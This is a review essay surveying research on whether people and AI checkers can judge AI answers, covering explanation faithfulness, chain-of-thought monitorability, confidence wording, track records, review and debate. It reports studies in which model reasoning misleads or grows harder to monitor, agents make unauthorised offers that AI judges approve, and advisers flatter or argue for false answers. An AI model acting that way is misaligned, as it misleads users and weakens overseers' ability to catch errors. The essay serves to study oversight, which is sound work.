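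All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%, and Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations. The average gain was highest for questions about diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures because the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, even though the numbers were still equal.

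A positive gain doesn't prove that an explanation reveals the real cause of an answer. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from a different model that had reached the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Across the five model families, other models' explanations produced about 88% to 95% of the gain from a model's own. Most of the benefit came from a plausible account of why any model might give that answer. The difference of 2 to 4 percentage points between the two gains is better evidence of faithfulness, because it suggests that a model's explanation contains information about its decisions that other models lack.

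The predictors in this experiment were all language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first after seeing its answer to a related question and then after also seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, only about 5% of the possible improvement, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

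The improvement in accuracy is about 14 predictions out of 700 and may be due to chance. Language models that did the same task gained much more, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The explanations that helped people most stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Some people changed a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer. GPT-4 is several generations old, so explanations from newer models may help people more.

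### What developers disclosed in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, but Astra's reasoning is less useful for checking this.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October. It quotes OpenAI's longer safety report on Astra, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than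 the company's earlier models, though Argon's reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic's tests still find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Davies and Bearman found that none of the three reports a full set of faithfulness tests. They recommend hint tests to detect reasoning that only justifies a settled answer, and tests that alter the steps to detect text that doesn't reflect the computation behind the answer. They also recommend rewording tests, which can show whether the answer depends on the exact wording of the reasoning rather than its meaning. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind's safety reports don't cover the subject systematically, so outsiders can't compare the companies' models on faithfulness. The audit covered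 only public documents, so it would miss any tests that the developers run but don't publish.

Better faithfulness scores would not guarantee that anyone could use the reasoning to catch mistakes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI analyses of security flaws in computer code in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They found some evidence that a step in the written reasoning reflected what influenced the model's verdict. But three other models, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

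Li, Ma and colleagues also warn that a summary can remove a model's hesitation and make its reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Hint tests and tests that alter the steps usually examine the full trace, so a developer could publish good scores for its traces without testing the summaries its customers read.

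## Do people adjust their reliance to stated confidence and past performance?

A user who can't judge an AI's reasoning can still look at the system's stated confidence and how often it has been right. But accurate confidence and a good record help users only if they rely more on confident answers and less on a system that keeps making mistakes.

### When the confidence figure is accurate

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each of 40 predictions, participants chose between their own answer and an AI's. Half of them also saw accurate figures for how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

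Participants without the figures chose the AI's answer about equally often whether or not it was likely to be right. Those with the figures chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when its confidence was below 60%. They therefore adjusted their reliance in the right direction, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. If the AI is right on 60% of doubtful cases and the person on 55%, and their errors are independent, the AI is right 55% of the time when they disagree. A person who rejects its doubtful answers therefore does worse than one who accepts them. A low confidence figure is useful mainly to someone who has a better source, such as the student with the charged ball, who has a teacher.

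Even a perfect response to a model's confidence could help people only so much, because confidence doesn't fully separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that, on factual questions, a right answer typically gets higher confidence than a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. In one of its examples, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers.

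### What people read into the wording

Chatbots rarely show how likely an answer is to be right, so most users have to estimate this from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimates with the models' own token probabilities. The 122 participants saw answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

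In another experiment with 179 people, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates closely followed this wording. Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, but people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

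Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. There, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations, but people's own answers did not improve. Like Zhang's participants, they had no better answer of their own. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

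Hedging improved people's answers in an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The 404 participants answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. When some of its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than when no answer had a hedge. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The improvement seems to have come from general caution, which helps when many of the answers are wrong and people can check other sources.

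Small changes of wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began with particular phrases:

| Opening words | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's | 8% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I am sure it's | 84% |
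| I am certain it's | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore come from only four people, but the overall range is far too wide to be due to chance.

Models don't always use confidence phrases as people do, so people's readings of those phrases can be a poor guide. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives the average probability that went with each phrase in GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions. "I think" went with 71% and "I'm confident" with 64.5%. A reader who took "I'm confident" as the stronger phrase would have relied more on the answers with the lower average probability.

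The meaning of a hedge also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedges are so common in Japanese that they signal little doubt.

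Rathi and colleagues estimated how often people would rely on a wrong answer by multiplying these rates by the share of a model's strongly worded answers that were wrong. Their estimates for GPT-4o were 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. They call the reliance excessive, but the English figures don't clearly support that. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time on the benchmark they used, so accepting two-thirds of them could be reasonable, or even too cautious, if looking up the answers takes time. The danger is greater with weaker models. Strongly worded English answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, were wrong 38% of the time, and people who see only the opening words can't tell which model wrote them.

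### Newer tests with displayed scores

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested displayed uncertainty scores on 192 people, who each judged four right and four wrong AI answers to medical questions. One group saw a single score that the model gave for its whole answer, and another saw scores it gave for each step of the argument. A third saw words shaded according to the model's token probabilities. The text of the answers was the same for everyone:

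| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the scores made people significantly more or less accurate. People who saw doubtful words shaded accepted both right and wrong answers about six percentage points more often, possibly because they took the unshaded words as confirmed. People who saw a score for each step clicked on a source in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, so the scores seem to have replaced some checking.

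The experiment used the scores an ordinary model produces, which are often too confident, so it doesn't show how people would respond to accurate ones.

The confidence an AI displays also affects how sure people feel about their own decisions. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

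### Learning from an adviser's record

Telling people about an AI's record may have little effect. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they got 49.8% of the questions right. If the AI did about as well on these questions as before, they would have scored far higher by copying it. People who were more confident in their own answers were less likely to switch. Judging from the published statistics, the experiment had only about 27 participants.

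Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, let people experience an adviser's record for themselves. Their four experiments followed roughly the same procedure:

1. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence.
2. They discussed four of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never.
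3. After each conversation they answered the question again. Participants in the feedback groups then learned the right answer.
4. In a fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

The shares of people who switched in the fifth conversation were:

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
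|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people received feedback, they relied much more on an AI adviser that had been right, but otherwise they did not distinguish a perfect record from a very poor one. In the third experiment, people without feedback relied more on the bad adviser by 10 points, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.351). That experiment is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned people to receive it or not.

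The percentages are lower in the third experiment because participants were more confident in their original answer to the last question. The first two experiments ended with a question the participant had felt unsure of. The third ended with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The 67% who followed the previously reliable adviser therefore gave up a correct answer. It was sensible to rely on the adviser's record, but doing so made them easier to mislead when its behaviour changed.

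Even with feedback, people adjusted their reliance only partly. In the first experiment, participants rated the reliability of the adviser that was never right at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% took its advice on a question they were unsure of. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is still useful, because one can choose the opposite answer.

People without feedback had some ability to detect bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time with a true answer and 48% of the time with a false one. But those who had resisted its false claims did not become more sceptical of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

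The third experiment also included groups who saw only a hint, such as "The correct answer is" followed by one of the options. When people got feedback, 25% followed a hint after four correct hints and 6% after four wrong ones. Conversation made the AI more persuasive overall, but there was no clear evidence that it made people respond more strongly to the AI's record.

### AI advisers compared with people

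Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%, so the AI had an advantage before it had a track record. It gained little from later correct answers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI "is lost rather than gained".

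The human advisers were other participants, who had no special knowledge and often had to argue against what they believed. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-5 was more convincing than an untrained stranger. People might rely on a doctor or a physics teacher as much as on GPT-5, or more. Participants were not told whether the adviser was a person or an AI, though 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one.

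The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, and the fourth used paid American adults recruited online. All the online participants received feedback, so only the students' results show what happens without it. Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and nobody earned more for accurate answers. A person who uses the same system at work for a year has more to lose and many more chances to notice mistakes. But real users rarely get immediate, authoritative feedback, and real advisers are rarely as easy to tell apart as the experiments' advisers, one of which was always right and the other never right.

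### Whether a reliable record is enough

How people respond to a good record is a separate question from whether that record justifies believing an answer whose reasoning they cannot follow. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that reliability can justify such a belief. They wrote about computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for a person to check. Their argument builds on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, people are justified in believing what they see in good light, even though most know little about how their eyes work.

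Durán and Formanek judge a program's reliability by its past successes, tests of the program against its mathematics and against measurements, agreement among different models, and the knowledge of experts. Someone therefore needs some insight into the method, but not necessarily the person who relies on the result.

An older objection to reliabilism also applies here. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. Norman suddenly believes that the president is in New York, and BonJour argued that this belief is irrational even though it is true. The students who talked to an always-right adviser without feedback were in a similar position, because they had little way of knowing that their adviser had been reliable. The objection is much weaker when a user knows the adviser's record.

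A harder objection is the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in 1998. The process that produces a belief can be classified in many ways, and each classification may give a different reliability. The answer about the charged ball comes from a particular AI system, but it is also an answer to a physics problem and to a problem about charged balls with cavities. If the system is right 95% of the time overall, 85% of the time in physics and 99% of the time on textbook problems about charge, the theory alone doesn't determine which figure the student should use.

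In practice, the student needs a record of comparable cases, and enough of them. Five right answers in a row are weak evidence, because a system that is right only 55% of the time will manage that about once in 20 attempts:

0.55⁵ = 5%

By the same standard, a user would need to see 59 right answers in a row to rule out an accuracy of 95% or less (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%), and few people ask an AI 59 similar questions and check every answer.

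The system also has to stay the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that updating an AI can lead people to accept or reject its advice at the wrong times, even when the new version is better overall. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 physics problems right, and all ten mistakes are on electricity problems. A user who learns this and checks only the electricity answers catches every mistake. An update raises the score to 95, but the five mistakes are now on mechanics problems. A user who still checks only the electricity answers will accept all five.

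Such changes are routine. GPT-4.5 became unavailable while Jones and colleagues were still running their experiments, so they used GPT-5 for the last one. When told to defend a false answer on the same set of questions, GPT-4.5 gave up 4.6% of the time and GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 also flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. Experience of how one model behaved when it was wrong would have been a poor guide to the other.

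### Where outcomes become known, and where they don't

Forecasting comes closest to meeting these conditions. Forecasters state probabilities in advance, the outcomes become known, and websites such as Metaculus score everyone on the same questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by about 20 points.

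Someone deciding how much to rely on an AI's forecast therefore has evidence that most users of AI advice lack. But the closing of the gap shows that a record soon goes out of date. Anyone judging AI forecasters in 2026 by their 2025 results would have relied on them too little. The scores also come from questions that were settled fairly quickly, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts for 2060, which nobody can score for decades.

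Many other questions give people little or no feedback to learn from. Jones and colleagues mention financial, dietary and career advice, whose results may arrive years later. Other results, such as an employer's rejection of a job application, have several possible causes, so people learn little from them about the quality of the advice. Some historical, political and personal questions never get a decisive answer. A person who asks an AI why a friend stopped calling may never find out whether its explanation was right, and so may know no more about its accuracy when they ask about another friendship.

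## Can checking keep up when the AI is more capable than the checker?

Even when there is no record to go by, someone can check each answer. But reviewers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and they have more chances to do this when the AI is right more often.

Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A reviewer spoils a share w of its right answers and repairs a share c of its wrong ones:

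accuracy after review = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Review improves on the AI's own accuracy only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers:

(1 − a) × c > a × w

A reviewer who repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones would change 100 answers like this:

| Right before review | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

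The same reviewer adds five points to the weaker system's accuracy and subtracts five from the stronger one's. The reviewer's repairs and new errors cancel out when a equals c / (c + w), which is 80% for this reviewer. To help an AI that is right 70% of the time, a reviewer must repair wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate of spoiling right ones. That ratio must exceed 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A better system's errors are probably also harder to find, which would lower c.

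Review can still help an accurate AI if the reviewer checks only doubtful answers. Suppose the AI that gets 90 of 100 right marks 20 answers as doubtful, and 12 of those are right. If the reviewer checks only those 20, they correct about three wrong answers and make one right answer wrong, for a total of 92. This works only if the AI tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

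The inequality also gives all mistakes equal weight. If an uncaught error does k times as much harm as a spoiled right answer, review is worthwhile when (1 − a) × c × k > a × w. If k is 10, the reviewer in the table is well worth having even when the AI is 90% accurate. So someone who approves an AI agent's bank transfers may be useful even if they block more good payments than bad ones.

### People and AI together

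A reviewer who is better at the task than the AI can meet this condition easily. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe two tasks from one study, which used the same interface for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

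To gain 17 points on the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers. On the hotel reviews, they changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule it.

They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tests with different scoring, they used Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of the typical spread of scores:

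g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

A correction then removes a bias that arises in small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues published *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find the experiments and extract the results. It covers only generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the earlier analysis. It contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The averages, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

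| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Both analyses found augmentation but not synergy. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems the analysis covered, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the losses are consistent with the inequality.

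Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and these may differ from the rest. The results also vary widely. I², an estimate of how much of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, was above 92% for both comparisons in both analyses, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

The agents screened 15,495 records, and they may also have missed studies, misread designs or copied the wrong statistics. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each stage and had a model from a different family check a larger sample. Even if a check of 30 papers finds no mistakes, nearly one paper in ten overall could still contain one. The second model may also misread a paper in the same way as the first.

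Experiments in which people and AI did different parts of a task showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). People may therefore contribute more by doing the part they are good at than by reviewing everything the AI does. But this is a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance.

### People as checkers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people who checked an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

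In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts at this task were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The second study tested three kinds of summary. People identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed between summaries. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

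For the third study, the researchers used a new interface that linked the list of requirements to the full record of the agent's actions. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it, compared with 73% with the ordinary interface. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The improvement came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary interface. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

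Experts can miss many errors too. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first gave their own ratings, then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

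The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. If they had been approving the AI's scores, and every disagreement had either corrected a wrong score or spoiled a sound one, their review would have improved the scores only if the AI was right less than about 81% of the time.

Dong and colleagues note that experts rarely changed their own ratings, even when they recognised that the AI's score was bad. But keeping their own rating was sensible in that case. The experts' ratings of the unaltered items did move closer to the reference answers after they saw the AI's scores. No group rated the videos a second time without AI, so some of that improvement may come from practice.

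The AI also found a mistake that all 12 experts had missed, in a biology video that placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. One expert admitted to not knowing enough to judge. The experts would probably have missed an AI's mistake on the same point too.

### When there is too much to check

Checking also has to keep up with the amount of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share of changes that developers later undid, one sign of faulty code, did not rise.

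This seems to show that checking kept pace, but human reviewers did not work faster. The company replaced human review of some changes with AI review and automatic approval. The number of undone changes is also an imperfect measure, because it includes only the faults that somebody noticed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar decline in human attention in public code for AI research. In most quarters, people other than the author were less likely to review changes that showed signs of AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. Reviewers also left fewer comments per line on all kinds of changes.

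Using AI to review code may not make it easier to handle more changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, did not support the idea that AI review eliminates this difficulty. However, developers may have adopted AI review because they already had too much to read.

People may also get worse at checking AI the longer they rely on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this an irony of automation, a term Lisanne Bainbridge introduced in 1983. An operator who rarely has to step in loses the skill and awareness needed to do it well. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that users who must approve one request after another stop reading the requests closely. They draw on earlier studies and did not run a new experiment, but their argument suggests that hour-long laboratory studies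 may overstate how well people check AI after a year of using it.

### AI as the checker

A company could avoid the shortage of reviewers by using a second AI, if that AI can recognise good work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

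The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, while other researchers would do so an estimated 77% of the time. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, and 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

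TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have succeeded, so it can't show who is right when a model and the experts disagree. A model with better judgement than the experts it might replace would still lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, had AI agents work a simulated day in an office where other AI systems played their colleagues. In one task, the agent is a television scheduler whose changes displace an advertiser's programme. It must not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager agrees. Written checks like this one determine whether the agent passes.

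The researchers then hid the checks and asked five leading models whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five rejected only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed. On checks that every quality reviewer had rated fair, the models' reasons treated the failures in these ways:

| What the model wrote about the failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Did not mention it | 47% |
| Described the act and approved of it | 39% |
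| Called it a problem but passed the run | 14% |

In the television task, two runs contained an unauthorised offer, and the models approved both in all 30 readings. Fable 5.2 detected that the offer came before the sales manager's answer, but concluded that the scheduler had the authority to give the slot away.

With the written checks, a single cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers on 97.8% of rulings while judging agents built on much stronger models. Whenever it disagreed with the reviewers about whether a whole run had passed, it was too lenient.

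AI checkers can also be too strict. Zihan Chen, Lei Zheng and colleagues tested five of them in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which has the same short title as the 2025 paper on stated confidence. Each checker saw a restaurant recommendation, the customer's requirements and a set of reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and a review always revealed which one.

The checkers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations. But when a recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully the AI had verified it, some checkers rejected more good ones, with the rate rising from 58% to 96% in the worst case. The rate barely changed for the two Claude models. Naming the restaurant beside each review greatly reduced the problem for the other three checkers, because they had often been unable to tell which restaurant a review described. A company that measured only how many errors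 its checker caught would have missed this problem.

### Debate with weaker judges

Debate between two AIs should help a judge who could not find the errors alone. Early experiments often compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had people judge debates about stories they could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. In consultancy, judges did worse as the consultant became more capable, because they agreed with it more often.

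These judges had an unusual advantage because the debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Debaters on an open question often have no agreed text to quote.

Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker models as judges. In one comparison, the stronger model chose which answer to defend, as a real adviser would. *Confirmation bias* reports that debate had no consistent overall advantage over consultancy in this setup. With debate, judges were more accurate when the stronger model was wrong and less accurate when it was right. In terms of the inequality, debate raised both c and w, so it would help less as the model improved.

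*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested a related method on people who knew that the AI was right most of the time. In the first of its two studies, 192 participants each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, then talked to an older OpenAI model that had been right on three of the four. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers.

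After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answers. The published counts give approximate values for the inequality. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, so c was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they ended up wrong in about 18% of the cases where the model had been right. A reviewer with these rates improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 68% of the time. The 37.5% overstates how often participants corrected the model themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had changed its own answer during the conversation.

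Reading arguments for both sides made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. The study tested only a brief version of debate, in which neither side replied to the other.

The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also saw its suggestions for what to look up. People with the suggestions got 73% right and people without them 74%, so neither group beat the AI. After their research, people had become more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have mostly looked for evidence that the answer was right, which is the bias named in the paper's title.

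In an earlier and more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses their data and finds that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right after longer conversations. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy beats the model alone only while people know things that the model doesn't.

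### Where checking has kept pace

In mathematics, a checker can be far less capable than the author it checks. Lean's kernel cannot come up with a proof, but it almost never accepts an invalid one or rejects a valid one, and after a rejection the AI only has to try again. Because the kernel makes so few errors, checking helps however capable the AI becomes.

The difference in capability between author and checker therefore seems to matter less than whether someone has stated in advance what counts as a mistake and whether the checker can see the evidence. A proof assistant meets both conditions. The restaurant checkers caught nearly every error because they had a list of requirements and a review that exposed the violation. CoworkerBench is the clearest evidence for the first condition, because a cheap model with written checks found failures that stronger models without those checks approved.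 People who checked the browser agent often lacked the evidence they needed, because they could not see what the agent had failed to look for.

The same division exists within safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that AI agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten faults in models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measured those faults, so the researchers could test each method without judging the agents' reasoning. But no benchmark shows which of two research proposals will be more valuable.

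Written standards can extend checking to more kinds of work, but people have to decide what goes into them. Coding agents generated 3,354 tasks for CoworkerBench, and researchers accepted only 100, after at least two weeks of revising the most promising. Reviewers still did not rate every check as fair. People have barely agreed on a standard for judging research proposals. In TASTE, experienced researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time before they discussed their scores.

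## Which questions have been studied and which have not

Deciding which research is missing also takes judgement, but some claims about gaps have much better evidence than others. A gap is counted when reviewers collected studies by stated rules and recorded, for example, how many of them tested doctors. It is asserted when researchers write that little work exists on a subject but give no count. It is inferred when a search found nothing, which may only mean that the searcher used the wrong search terms.

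Each claimed gap is worth checking for counterexamples, which often narrow the gap without closing it. For example, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate between AIs as "primarily theoretical". But experiments with human and AI judges had appeared by 2024, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three of them. A narrower gap remains, since there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

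### Who took part, and with what AI

Raees and Papangelis give the clearest count of who takes part in reliance experiments. They searched two databases for peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior, and kept 22 of 729 results. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, mostly lay people or online workers. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of running a real one, and about ten gave participants tasks outside their expertise.

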